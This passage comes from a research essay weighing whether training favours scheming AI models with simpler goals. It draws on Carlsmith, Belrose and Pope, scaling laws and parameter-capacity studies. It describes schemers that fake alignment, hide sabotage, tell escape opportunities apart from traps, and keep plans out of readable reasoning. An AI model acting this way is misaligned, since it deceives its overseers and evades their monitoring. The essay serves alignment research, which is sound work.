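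A more serious problem would arise if goals had no separate size to measure because they are tangled up with the model's skills, as Carlsmith suspects. Counting labels would then be a poor way to estimate how many parameters a different goal would free, and the true number could be much larger. But the argument from spare parameters would also be weaker. It depends on training replacing a larger goal with a smaller one while leaving the model's skills in place, which may not be possible if goals and skills are tangled together.

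Christiano suggested to Carlsmith that small savings might also matter more early in training, when SGD has shaped few of the parameters into anything useful and capacity may be scarcer than the network's size would imply. If only a million parameters were doing useful work, 50 of them would be one part in 20,000. This is the best reason to doubt that a trillion is the right number to divide by. However, a model that undeveloped would hardly understand its own training, and it can't scheme until it does. Scarcity would also make a schemer's extra reasoning more of a burden, and Carlsmith saw no reason to think that early training favours one side over the other.

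### A schemer that wants hydrogen

If training selected strongly for simple goals, and the path it took made no difference to where it ended, schemers should have some very odd goals. Suppose "maximize hydrogen" is the simplest long-term goal for a model that knows a lot about the world. Carlsmith points out that a developer could then reward the model only for gold coins and end up with a schemer that wants to maximize hydrogen, although hydrogen never mattered in training.

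Carlsmith doubted that this would happen, though partly because he thought the route probably does make a difference. The schemers in most accounts want something related to their training. A model that collected gold coins might come to want gold things, or to follow its curiosity, for all time. Human goals are also related to reproduction in ways we can understand, even though people don't aim to spread their genes.

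One could avoid the odd prediction by saying that training makes the things it involves easier to point to. People probably find "threat" a simpler idea than "hydrogen" because threats mattered more to their ancestors. But few things matter more in training than the specified goal and the reward. If gold things become easy to point to because they came up so often, so do "get gold coins on this episode" and "get reward", and a schemer saves less. The schemer keeps an advantage only if some long-term goal is even easier to point to.

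Strong selection for simpler goals also undermines the usual motive for scheming. A schemer earns reward now so that training won't change its goal. But if training will keep simplifying the goal anyway, a model that wants gold things for all time can expect to end up with a simpler goal, such as wanting hydrogen, and scheming won't help it get more gold things. Only a model whose goal is already about as simple as possible could expect to keep it.

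Hubinger suggested a way around this in discussion with Carlsmith. The model might reason that it should be the sort of model that plays along, because there is some chance that it is the one training's biases favour. Carlsmith replied that a model wouldn't see such a chance if it could tell that its goal wasn't yet as simple as possible. His objection seems right for a model that can tell this, but one that is unsure how simple its goal is might still play along.

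### Objections and revisions since 2023

Carlsmith concluded that schemers probably can have simpler goals than other models, but the difference may be quite small. Partly for that reason, he found the simplicity argument much less persuasive than the counting argument.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) rejected both arguments. They objected that "simple" often means little more than "likely". In a language that gives short descriptions to likely hypotheses, a schemer has a short description only if it was likely to begin with, so the description can't be a reason to expect one. Carlsmith had warned against the same confusion. "The murderer is a man" may seem simpler than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog", but only because more suspects fit it. An argument about parameters avoids this circularity because a network has a definite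 number of them, regardless of how likely anyone thinks schemers are.

Belrose and Pope also parodied the argument that training favors schemers because their goals are simpler. A network that merely memorizes its training examples can do something very simple on all other inputs, such as always giving the same answer. By the argument's logic, training should prefer such networks, yet networks usually learn patterns that hold for new examples. Carlsmith answered that fitting the training data and then switching to a completely different rule doesn't look simple to him. Counting parameters supports his answer, because the network would have to store the examples, or some way of recognizing them, and that could take more room than a general rule. The parody is more of a problem for people who call a goal simple without counting the parameters the rest of the network needs.

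Belrose and Pope also doubt that training would produce a general planning engine with a replaceable goal, because such an engine would be inefficient. It would have to keep information that is useless for its current goal but might be useful for another, and it couldn't take shortcuts that work for only one task. Belrose and Pope give no figures, but if they are right, the engine that comes with a compact goal could easily use far more than 50 extra parameters.

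In a comment on their essay, Carlsmith called simplicity arguments weak, mainly because a schemer has to do extra reasoning. In one illustration, he had put that reasoning at about 0.1 percent of a model's computation.

Fifty bits would matter far more if training favoured short descriptions directly, but even then they might not be decisive. Discussing the counting argument, Carlsmith imagines 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal. If a training step can halve the number of remaining goals, 100 steps' worth of selection against schemers would cancel those odds, and a large training run may have more than a million steps. *Physics of RL* (2026) similarly finds, in a toy model of how reasoning about reward emerges, that more varied training can outweigh a lower starting probability for such reasoning. Both cases depend on the direction of selection, and Carlsmith's example holds only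 if training actually selects against schemers.

*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* (2025) offers a rough estimate of how much information a motivation takes up. A few megabytes of examples seem to be enough to turn an ordinary language model into one that reasons at length, and most of that teaches the model how to solve particular kinds of problem. The post guesses that a few kilobytes at most would be enough to make a model try hard and use what it already knows. Three kilobytes is 24,000 bits, which at one parameter per bit is about one part in 40 million of a trillion-parameter model. This is hundreds of times larger than Carlsmith's 50, but it covers a whole disposition, while his figure is the difference between two goals. The guess still gives a rough upper limit on the saving, because a schemer can't save more on its motivation than the other model's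 motivation takes up.

Anders and Alex, in *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* (2026), give a reason to expect long-term goals that is unrelated to saving parameters. Text about AI often refers to a model by name, as if all its running copies were one individual. A model trained on such text may start reinforcement learning inclined to seek reward for all its copies, and therefore to seek reward beyond the current episode.

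*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) comes closest to reviving the argument that a simpler goal saves capacity. It compares a single general motive with a patchwork of motives, each suited to a few situations, such as passing tests when writing code and pleasing the user in conversation. The general motive might produce rewarded behaviour in all those situations with fewer parameters. This saving could be much larger than 50 parameters. In an invented example, if a model needed a separate motive for each of 1,000 situations, and each took 50 parameters, one general motive would save almost 50,000. That is still only about one part in 20 million of a trillion-parameter model.

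The larger saving isn't specific to schemers, because wanting reward is as general a motive as wanting paperclips and working for reward to get them. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* also describes how simplicity could count against schemers, much as in Christiano's argument about circuits. If a schemer never gets the chance to turn against its developers in training, strong enough pressure to save parameters could remove its machinery for doing so and leave a model that simply wants reward.

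## 2023 to 2024: What scheming costs, and whether training notices

A schemer has to do some thinking that other models can skip. If that thinking reduces reward by more than the freed parameters increase it, a simpler goal gives the schemer no overall advantage. In 2023, Carlsmith estimated that the share of a model's computation used for this thinking is about a thousand times the share of its parameters saved by the simpler goal. Both shares are so small that training may not be sensitive to either.

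### The extra reasoning

A training saint whose goal is to collect coins sees a coin and collects it. A schemer whose goal is to make paperclips first has to reason that a high score in training will help it make them. Carlsmith thinks a capable model could plausibly work this out without much trouble, and the idea may even have been in its training data. When he asked GPT-4 what Hubinger meant by deceptive alignment, it could explain.

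Working out when to stop pretending is probably harder, at least for a model only somewhat more capable than people. Its developers may set traps, such as a fake opportunity to escape, and a schemer that falls for one reveals itself. Carlsmith compares this to deciding whether to start a coup in a police state, where the police control much of what people hear and keep trying to trick them into disloyalty. A schemer may get caught if it doesn't check carefully whether an opportunity is real, but too much checking leaves less thought for its task and loses reward. If it waits until it is certain, the good work it does while waiting may help its developers close off the opportunity.

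A schemer could also start doing damage while still under supervision, such as by hiding flaws in the code it writes. It would then have to hide the sabotage, and it would lose reward whenever the sabotage made its work worse. A spy on the Manhattan Project who only pretended to be loyal could act like any other employee, but not if he also sabotaged the work. Carlsmith's estimate leaves out sabotage under supervision because scheming doesn't require it.

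How much effort deception takes also depends on whom the schemer has to fool. A murderer has to invent an alibi and keep the details straight, while an innocent suspect only has to remember where he was. But an adult bluffing against children hardly has to try, and Carlsmith suspects that people who think scheming takes little effort are imagining a similar gap between the model and its overseers. In his comparison, though, even a small amount of extra effort counts against scheming overall if it exceeds the benefit of a simpler goal.

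### Ten steps in ten thousand

Carlsmith imagines a network that passes its input once through 1,000 layers and can perform fewer than 10,000 sequential steps. He supposes that deciding to do well in training takes at least ten of these steps, and that the model must finish them before it can start working for reward. He compares this with his estimate that a goal involving a concept like honesty takes up at most a millionth of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model.

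- Cost of deciding: 10 ÷ 10,000 = 0.1% of the computation.
- Saving from a simpler goal: 1,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000,000 = 0.0001% of the parameters.

Scheming uses 1,000 times as much capacity as the simpler goal frees up. Under his other estimate, in which the simpler goal frees up only 50 parameters, it uses 20 million times as much.

These are percentages of different things, so their ratio isn't a ratio of rewards. For the saving in parameters to outweigh the extra computation, a given percentage of parameters would have to add more than a thousand times as much reward as the same percentage of computation. Carlsmith thought it would be strange to expect this without further argument. He also called the calculation initial and hazy, and invited people who know more about network design to improve on it.

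The assumption that the rest of the network is idle during the ten steps matters a lot. If the steps occupy 1% of the network's width while the other 99% works on the task, the capacity used for scheming falls to 0.001%, only ten times the capacity saved. If they occupy 0.1% of the width, the two amounts are equal, though scheming would still use 20,000 times the capacity freed by saving 50 parameters. The number of layers matters too. With 100 layers instead of 1,000, and the same number of steps per layer, ten steps would be 1% of the total.

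A network that can feed its results back into itself has more steps available, so ten steps would be a smaller share. A model with some form of memory could also decide once and store the decision. But a stored decision takes up space, and Carlsmith points out that this starts to look like the space a goal takes up. Once a stored rule like "do well in training" is producing good behaviour, SGD might also keep the rule and remove the schemer's original goal, leaving a model that wants reward but no longer as a means to that goal. The result of checking for a chance to defect is harder to store, because it may change.

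### Models that reason in text

Many current language models write long chains of reasoning before they answer. They write this text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token takes one pass through the network. Later passes can use the text from earlier ones, so the model has the feedback and memory that Carlsmith's network lacked. The invented cases below show how the amount of extra computation varies, assuming a schemer needs 20 tokens to decide and 20 more each time it checks for a chance to defect.

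| Task | Extra tokens | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens, one decision | 20 | 0.2% |
| 1,000,000 tokens, one decision | 20 | 0.002% |
| 1,000,000 tokens, one decision and 500 checks | 10,020 | About 1% |

On a long task, the decision takes almost no tokens and the checking takes the most. These extra tokens directly reduce reward if the developer penalizes length. Otherwise, the model can write 20 more tokens without giving up any work on the task, and may lose almost no reward.

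However, anyone can read a model's written reasoning. A schemer that keeps its plans out of that text has to make them within single forward passes, where the number of layers strictly limits how many sequential steps it can take, as a comment on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out. Written reasoning therefore makes scheming easier mainly when nobody checks it or when the schemer can disguise what it writes.

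Carlsmith suggests that developers could deliberately make scheming a greater disadvantage in training by putting models under time pressure, limiting their computation, making them plan in text that people can follow, and setting better traps. Some of these measures would also make the models less useful, so competition limits how far a developer can go.

### Does the reasoning use parameters too?

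In his comparison, Carlsmith counts the schemer's extra reasoning as computation. Quintin Pope, replying to him in 2023, argued that it uses parameters as well. A network can carry out a step of reasoning only if some of its parameters have the values that step requires. If Pope is right, the schemer may not save any parameters.

Pope made the point with an image generator that draws a llama in its early layers, deletes it, and then draws the picture someone asked for. Such generators are uncommon even though there are many possible llamas, because drawing any llama requires particular parameters in the early layers, while a generator that doesn't draw one can have almost any parameters there. Pope thinks a schemer's goal is like the llama. Many goals could motivate scheming, but having one and reasoning from it to "do well in training" takes circuits that a more direct model can leave out.

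Pope also argued that networks favour short chains of reasoning over long ones, even when both use the same number of parameters. In a network with 12 layers, a circuit that needs six consecutive layers can start in any of 7 places. Two separate circuits that need three layers each can start in any of 10 places, which gives 100 combinations. If training is more likely to find solutions that fit in more ways, it will tend to find the two short circuits. A schemer's reasoning from paperclips to coins is a long chain. This would be a direct bias of training, though, and would count against schemers even if they earned the same reward.

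Hubinger replied that Pope had left out the hard part, working out what doing well in training involves. A model whose goal is simply to do well has to store some specification of what that means, whereas a schemer can store any long-term goal and derive the specification from it. The schemer's reasoning might therefore replace a large amount of memorized detail about training and make the whole model smaller.

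Pope had expected this reply. He answered that the circuits that work out the specification still have to be in the network, whatever goal activates them, so they count towards its size. Hubinger agreed that the circuits count, but not that a network could always save space by storing the answer instead of working it out, since networks don't memorize all the text they learn to predict.

They were disagreeing about which of two quantities is larger. The schemer is smaller if

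parameters for its goal + parameters used only for its extra reasoning < parameters for the other model's specification of what to do.

With invented numbers, the answer depends on whether the other model stores a full specification or only a pointer.

| | Full specification | Pointer to existing knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Other model's specification | 10,000 | 51 |
| Schemer's goal | 1 | 1 |
| Schemer's extra reasoning | 2,000 | 2,000 |
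| Schemer's saving | 7,999 | −1,950 |

Hubinger's reply works if real models are like the first column. But Kirk's objection to Hubinger's 2022 talk applies here too, since the other model's goal can point to knowledge that the schemer also needs. The second column therefore looks closer to the truth. In that column, the schemer loses if its extra reasoning needs more than 50 parameters of its own. That reasoning might need surprisingly few, since a general planner can use the same circuits to reason from a paperclip goal as from anything else. The schemer seems more likely to need extra parameters to tell whether a chance to escape is real or a trap. To settle the question, researchers would have to find the parameters that only the extra reasoning uses and compare them with those that only a stored specification uses.

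Pope also doubted that networks could do this kind of reasoning without being trained for it. He cited the "reversal curse", the finding that language models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". Carlsmith didn't think this was strong evidence about scheming. The evidence is even weaker for models that can work through a problem in text, because they don't have to make every inference in one pass.

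### How finely does training select?

All these comparisons assume that very small differences can sway training. Carlsmith, in *On "slack" in training*, treats this as an open question that affects many arguments about scheming. He suspects that developers could reduce slack by training for longer and on more data. He leans towards wanting less slack, because strict training at least makes the kind of model that results easier to predict.

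The researcher Alex Turner objected to this whole style of argument. He thought that a model's loss, the error that training tries to reduce, doesn't constrain the result tightly enough to conclude that training will produce whichever model has slightly lower loss. He pointed out that developers often stop training early to use their computers more efficiently, although more training would reduce the loss further. He also cited distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one. The small network can reach a much lower loss than a network of the same size trained from scratch until it stops improving, so ordinary training can miss better solutions that would fit in the same number of parameters.

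Turner also thought the theory was too imprecise to help. His example was an impressive result that guaranteed at most 2.7% error on handwritten digits, for a network whose measured error was 2%. An argument about scheming that depends on a millionth of a model's parameters needs far more precision than that.

Hubinger found it obvious that training selects for algorithms that achieve low loss, even if they never think about loss. Turner asked what this meant in practice. SGD makes small local changes rather than choosing between a finished schemer and saint.

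Turner's examples are good evidence that training doesn't find the best possible model of a given size, but they don't show that it ignores small improvements within reach, since SGD can follow even a small gradient. So the outcome depends on whether a series of small changes leads from one kind of model to the other, with each change improving the score. A model halfway between wanting coins and wanting paperclips might well do worse than a model that wants only one of them.

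Slack weakens both the argument from spare parameters and the argument from extra reasoning. Carlsmith says other factors could easily outweigh both differences, such as how much room a model has to write out its reasoning or when its developers stop training. The table uses his figures and assumes that equal shares of parameters and computation are worth the same reward.

| Smallest difference that affects training | Saving of 0.0001% | Cost of 0.1% |
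|---|---|---|
| 1% | No effect | No effect |
| 0.01% | No effect | Counts against the schemer |
| 0.00001% | Counts for the schemer | Counts against it 1,000 times as much |

On these figures, if training is sensitive enough for the capacity saved by a simpler goal to matter, the extra resources scheming uses also matter. If training is insensitive to both, neither the argument from spare parameters nor this argument that schemers are unlikely works. People would then have to rely on what they already believed about schemers.

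A simple model gives a rough idea of where the threshold might lie. Suppose each training step pushes the network towards one kind of model, and this push is a fixed fraction *d* of the random variation between batches of examples. After *N* steps, the pushes add up to *N* × *d*, while the random variation adds up to about the square root of *N*. The total push exceeds the random variation once *N* is larger than 1 ÷ *d*². If *d* is 0.1%, that takes about a million steps, which a large training run might have. If *d* is 0.0001%, it takes about a trillion. Real training is much messier, but very small advantages probably do need far more steps than slightly larger ones.

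Some experimental evidence suggests that large models can keep reasoning they don't need. In the discussion of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Hubinger pointed to his team's *Sleeper Agents* experiments, which trained models to misbehave when they saw a certain cue and to reason deceptively about it. Later safety training removed the deceptive reasoning from small models but not from large ones. Turner replied that the researchers had trained this behaviour in directly. Deceptive reasoning that a model developed because of some other goal might be easier or harder to remove. The result suggests that extra reasoning can be too small a burden for training to remove it, but not that training would create such reasoning.

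### Goals without a slot

The argument from spare parameters works only if a model's goal can shrink while its abilities stay the same. *Clean vs messy goal-directedness*, a part of Carlsmith's report, describes such a model as a "goal slot" attached to a "goal-pursuing engine". Belrose and Pope think real networks have no such slot. In their view, training produces many habits triggered by different situations, and a goal is a label people use to summarize the resulting behaviour.

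They argue that even a system with an explicit internal score needn't have that score as its goal. In their example, a hospital planner uses a language model to propose many plans for an operation and a second network to estimate how likely each is to lead to a lawsuit, then picks the plan with the lowest estimate. Its behaviour depends as much on what the language model tends to propose as on the estimates. If it considered vastly more plans, it would probably pick one that the second network wrongly rates as low-risk, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate, but it wouldn't start plotting against lawyers.

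The part that scores the plans is the closest thing this planner has to a goal, and it could be quite small. But its size is a poor measure of how much of the system determines what the planner pursues. Replacing it with a smaller scorer would also change which plans the planner picks, so the planner's performance might change too.

Carlsmith replied that explicit goals seem to explain a lot of what people do. Someone buys a plane ticket because they want to go to New York, and they have some representation of New York and of how the ticket will get them there. He thinks a model that plans this way has a goal in a fairly strong sense. He agreed that scheming would be a much stranger idea if saying that models have goals were only a loose way of speaking.

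His reply is a better defense of the possibility of schemers than of the argument from spare parameters. A goal as explicit as "go to New York" may need only a pointer. The more clearly a goal is separated from the rest of the model, the less room it is likely to take up.

Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, was more sympathetic to this objection than to Belrose and Pope's attack on counting arguments. He accepted that people could reasonably doubt the goal slot, but saw that as a separate dispute. He also explained how a network might be more likely to end up with long-term goals even if they saved no space. If a network makes many predictions about the world and its goal is a weighted combination of them, a random combination is far more likely to depend mostly on long-run outcomes than to match reward almost exactly. Both kinds of combination can have the same number of weights,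 so long-term goals could be more likely without taking up less space.

Another commenter questioned whether training a whole network at once rules out separate parts, since evolution shaped whole organisms and they still developed distinct organs. One of the essay's two authors replied that modularity, the idea of separate parts, had turned out to be too vague to be useful. Even if the general idea is too vague, the argument from spare parameters needs only one specific kind of separation, between a model's goals and its capabilities.

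### What if the goal is thousands of habits?

If Belrose and Pope are right about habits, the argument from spare parameters may look stronger at first. A training saint's concern for being helpful might consist of checking its code before handing it over, admitting when it doesn't know something, noticing when a user is upset, and thousands of other habits. Together, these could take up far more space than one concept.

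Suppose there are 10,000 such habits and each takes a million parameters, as many as Carlsmith allowed for a concept like honesty. Together they would take 10 billion parameters, or 1% of a trillion-parameter model. If a schemer could replace them all with one compact goal, it would save ten times the 0.1% that Carlsmith estimated for its extra reasoning, at least in percentage terms. If each habit took only 10,000 parameters, the saving would be 0.01%, a tenth of that estimate.

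Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and it isn't clear how to find out. Researchers would have to locate a goal inside a model before they could count its parameters, and *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) identifies technical and conceptual problems both with inferring goals from behaviour and with looking for them inside a model.

But the schemer has to earn the same reward, so it also has to check its code, admit ignorance and notice when a user is upset. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* makes the general point that very different motives can lead to nearly identical behaviour in training. The habits that produce this behaviour therefore can't disappear just because the motive changes. If the schemer keeps them, they take up as much capacity as before, and it still has to store its own goal.

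Instead of storing habits, a schemer could work out what to do in each situation from its knowledge of what training rewards. That might save space, but it would take more computation, and the model would still need detailed knowledge of what training rewards in thousands of situations. Carlsmith also suspects that the schemer might do the job less well. He imagines two people stacking bricks for a million years, one because he loves it and the other because he will eventually get money to make paperclips. He would bet on the one who loves it, who has probably developed useful tastes and habits along the way. He gives this argument little weight, since people get tired and distracted in ways an AI may not. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* adds that a schemer could use fast habits for routine work and reason from its goal only in unusual situations. It would then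 be storing the habits again.

Even if working things out did save a lot of space, a reward-on-the-episode seeker could save that space too, using the same knowledge and reasoning. It also wouldn't have to connect reward to paperclips or look for chances to escape. The schemer's remaining advantage would again be the difference between two pointers.

A schemer could save more space than a saint only by dropping something that the saint stores but that never affects its score, perhaps a disposition to be kind in situations that never come up in training. But if using those parameters for something else would earn more reward, training would favor repurposing them in the saint too.

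## 2022 to 2026: What a few spare parameters are worth

Step 4 of the argument is that the parameters a schemer saves will earn it more reward. The 2023 estimates of the saving range from 50 parameters to a millionth of a trillion-parameter model. Both look tiny, but they could still matter if performance rose steeply with size. One way to check is to use scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's loss from its number of parameters and the amount of data it trained on.

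### From parameters to loss

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who in 2022 trained more than 400 language models with between 70 million and about 16 billion parameters. Their formula is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the loss from having too little data.

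Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of these training runs from a chart and found that the original team's fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their corrected version is

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366.

The correction mainly changed E and the data term. The exponent on N rose only from 0.339 to 0.348, with a standard error of 0.02.

Suppose a simpler goal frees a share *s* of the parameters. The model then has, in effect, N(1 + *s*) parameters for the same work, and the second term becomes

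A/(N(1 + *s*))^a ≈ (A/N^a) × (1 − *a* × *s*).

The loss from having too few parameters therefore falls by a share of about *a* times *s*. With *a* at 0.348:

- Freeing one millionth of the model lowers that term by about 3 parts in 10 million.
- Freeing 50 parameters in a trillion lowers it by about 2 parts in 100 billion.

In a trillion-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the parameter term is only about 0.03, out of a total loss of nearly 1.9. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, that ratio of tokens to parameters is roughly the best use of a fixed computing budget. By the same formula, 50 extra parameters would lower the loss as much as about 1,100 extra training tokens, or a couple of pages of text added to 20 trillion tokens. An extra millionth of the model would be equivalent to about 22 million tokens.

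The formula has a known weakness, which is that it treats parameters and data as if they worked independently. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that they don't. Increasing both together lowers the loss by more than the two separate effects add up to. They proposed

L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

and fitted it to two large sets of training runs. On models larger than any used in the fit, it cut the average error from 1.48% to 0.47% in one set and from 0.83% to 0.39% in the other.

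In this version, freeing a share *s* of the parameters lowers the loss above the floor E by at most a share *k* × α × *s*. The fitted values put *k* × α between 0.13 and 0.24, below 0.348. But the fitted floor is also lower, so there is more loss left to remove. For a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, both fits give roughly twice the gain that the older formula does. This estimate is rough because that scale is far beyond the models Videau and colleagues trained.

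The exponent also depends on the data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) gets 0.347 from the same runs Besiroglu and colleagues used, though it finds that more flexible statistical methods predict those runs better than the formula does. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) reports 0.485 for computer code. The survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) cites an influential 2020 estimate of 0.076. Using the highest of these exponents instead of the lowest changes the percentage gain by a factor of about six, but the gain is so small that this hardly matters.

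Even the best of these formulas misses measured losses by 0.3% or 0.4% on average, so nobody can check its prediction for a change of 3 parts in 10 million. The formulas also compare networks of different sizes, each trained separately, so they give the average value of a little extra capacity. That may differ from the value of the particular capacity that a different goal would free up.

Freeing a fixed number of parameters also lowers the loss more in a smaller model. Under the corrected formula, freeing 50 parameters lowers the loss about 11,000 times as much in a model with a billion parameters as in one with a trillion. Even in the smaller model, it lowers the parameter-limited term by only about 2 parts in 100 million.

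### From loss to reward

Schemers, if they arise, may well arise during reinforcement learning, where the score is reward rather than loss. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) measured how reward depends on model size in this kind of training. They trained Qwen2.5 language models on about 50,000 mathematics problems and tested them on 500 others. The models had between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters and shared one architecture.

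| Parameters | Share of test problems failed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 94% |
| 3 billion | 86% |
| 7 billion | 71% |
| 14 billion | 61% |
| 32 billion | 49% |
| 72 billion | 44% |

Larger models fail less often. The failure rate falls fastest between 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, where it drops by 14 percentage points. At that rate, a model with a millionth more parameters would solve about one more problem in every 6 million. At the slower rate between 32 billion and 72 billion, it would solve about one more in every 14 million. At that slower rate, 50 extra parameters in a trillion would add one in roughly 280 billion. By comparison, results for the 72-billion-parameter model varied by about 1.4 percentage points between runs.

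Tan and colleagues also measured how quickly models of each size improve as reinforcement learning continues. Their formula for this learning efficiency is

*k*(N) = K / (1 + N₀/N)

where K is an upper limit and N₀ is the size at which a model reaches half of it. (This *k* is unrelated to the one in the previous formula.) Their estimates of N₀ range from 8.5 billion to 28 billion parameters. With N₀ at 17 billion, a trillion-parameter model is already at 98% of the limit, and freeing a share *s* of its parameters would raise its learning efficiency by only about *s*/60. This extrapolates far beyond 72 billion parameters, and the experiments cover only mathematics.

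A much larger model can gain a lot more from reinforcement learning than a smaller one. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) compared a model with 8 billion parameters with a much larger one, which passed the smaller model's final performance after a sixth of the computation. But across three runs of the same training recipe, the estimated final success rate varied by about 0.02 either way, on a scale from 0 to 1. With that much variation, no experiment of this kind could detect the effect of a millionth more parameters, though this doesn't settle the question of slack, which is how small a difference training can respond to.

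Reward can also jump when an agent improves only slightly. An agent that almost finds a door may earn nothing, while a slightly better one gets through and collects everything behind it. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, where they trained agents on two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. Average game scores did not follow a smooth enough curve to predict the results of larger runs, so they switched to Elo ratings, the system used for chess players, based on which of two agents scored higher on the same level. These ratings rose steadily, by about 224 points in Craftax for every tenfold increase in computation.

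That figure gives another estimate of what size is worth. When an agent is the best size for its computing budget, a small percentage increase in size raises its Elo rating as much as an equal percentage increase in computation. Increasing either by a millionth would add about 0.0001 Elo points, or about 14 extra wins in 100 million games between otherwise equal agents.

Jumps in the raw score as capacity grows do little to strengthen the argument from spare parameters. A millionth more capacity can carry a model over a threshold only if the model is already within a millionth of it. A few models might be that close and would gain a lot, but the average gain across models of many sizes is no larger than if reward rose smoothly.

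### What it means to free a parameter

Every parameter in an ordinary network exists throughout training, and most serve several functions at once. "Freeing" a parameter is therefore a misleading phrase, because it suggests that some parameters are unused until needed. The amount that the parameters have to represent together can change, however.

Zheng and colleagues may have observed a network reusing capacity in this way. In Craftax, an agent usually has to defeat at least eight enemies to open the door to the next level. On the first level the door is already open, but stone surrounds it. Agents learned to fight first because it was easier, then learned to reach the door and stopped fighting. During this change a smaller network did better than a larger one, although the larger one did better with either less or more training. Zheng and colleagues conjecture that the agents moved capacity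 from fighting to finding a path, so they didn't need a larger network, and the smaller one could play more of the game on the same computing budget.

This is a small-scale version of step 3, in which training puts freed capacity to another use. However, the agents gave up a whole skill that still earned some reward. They kept the same kind of goal throughout, so the experiment doesn't show that a simpler goal frees capacity.

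Researchers who study the insides of networks often describe what a network represents as a set of features, each corresponding to a direction in the space of a layer's internal values. A layer with 1,000 values has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another. Networks can store more features than that by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. This overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, others that overlap with it seem slightly active too.

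Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, turned this into a measure of capacity. If the vector W_i gives the direction and strength of feature *i*, its capacity is

C_i = (W_i · W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i · W_j)²

where the sum runs over all features, including *i* itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1. The more it overlaps with them, the lower its capacity, and a feature the layer ignores has none. The capacities in a layer can't add up to more than its number of dimensions.

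For example, a layer with two dimensions can hold three equally strong features if their vectors point 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two vectors is then −1/2, so each feature has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4), or 2/3, and the three add up to 2. If the network drops the third feature, the other two can move to right angles and each reach a capacity of 1. The network still has the same number of parameters, but the remaining features no longer interfere. In a layer where a million features share the space equally, dropping one would increase the capacity of each of the others by only about one part in a million.

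Scherlis and colleagues then worked out how a network would divide its capacity to make its loss as low as possible. At the best division, there is some value λ such that:

- For a feature with partial capacity, a little more would lower the loss by exactly λ per unit.
- For a feature with full capacity, the last unit was worth at least λ.
- For a feature with no capacity, the first unit would be worth at most λ.

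If two features didn't meet the first condition, moving capacity from one to the other would lower the loss, so the division wouldn't be the best one.

A small amount of freed capacity, δ, is therefore worth λ × δ, however valuable the network's other features are. The network already gives arithmetic, for example, the capacity it needs, so a bit more room only lets it represent a marginal feature slightly more clearly.

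The same condition applies to whatever represents the saint's goal. If that representation has partial capacity, trimming it slightly loses λ per unit and gains λ per unit elsewhere, so there is no net benefit. A schemer could benefit from dropping a representation entirely, but it can't drop the concepts that make up the specified goal, because it needs them too.

This result doesn't depend on the exact definition of capacity. Scherlis and colleagues assume only that more capacity never makes the loss worse and that the network can reach any division of capacity within the limits. Training might still leave a real network far from the best division. Extra capacity could then be worth more in some places than the result implies, but the network could also improve by redistributing the capacity it already has, without a new goal.

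### How many parameters hold 50 bits?

Carlsmith's estimate that a schemer saves 50 parameters assumes that each parameter stores one bit. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many bits per parameter language models store when they learn facts. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each one a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and trained language models from scratch on biographies written from these details. Because the details were random, a model could get them right only by storing them, and the researchers could calculate the minimum number of bits needed to do so.

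The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Describing one of the invented people takes about 48 bits, given 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 majors, 263 employers and two pronouns. This happens to give a sense of scale for Carlsmith's pointer, since a 50-bit saving in a trillion-parameter model would make room for roughly one more such person.

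In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) got a higher figure using data with no patterns. They trained small models (100,000 to 20 million parameters) on sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each sequence contains 704 bits, and a model can predict its tokens better than chance only by memorizing them. As the researchers added sequences, the total each model memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. These figures are lower bounds on capacity, since training may not find the best way to store the data.

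Estimates vary with the setup. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) finds that small models memorizing random labels store only about 0.8 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) finds that when a small set of parameters is added to a trained model with 1.5 billion parameters, the added parameters can store at least 2 bits each.

| Measurement | Bits per parameter | Parameters needed for 50 bits |
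|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 14 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 25 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | 1 | 50 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.8 | About 60 |

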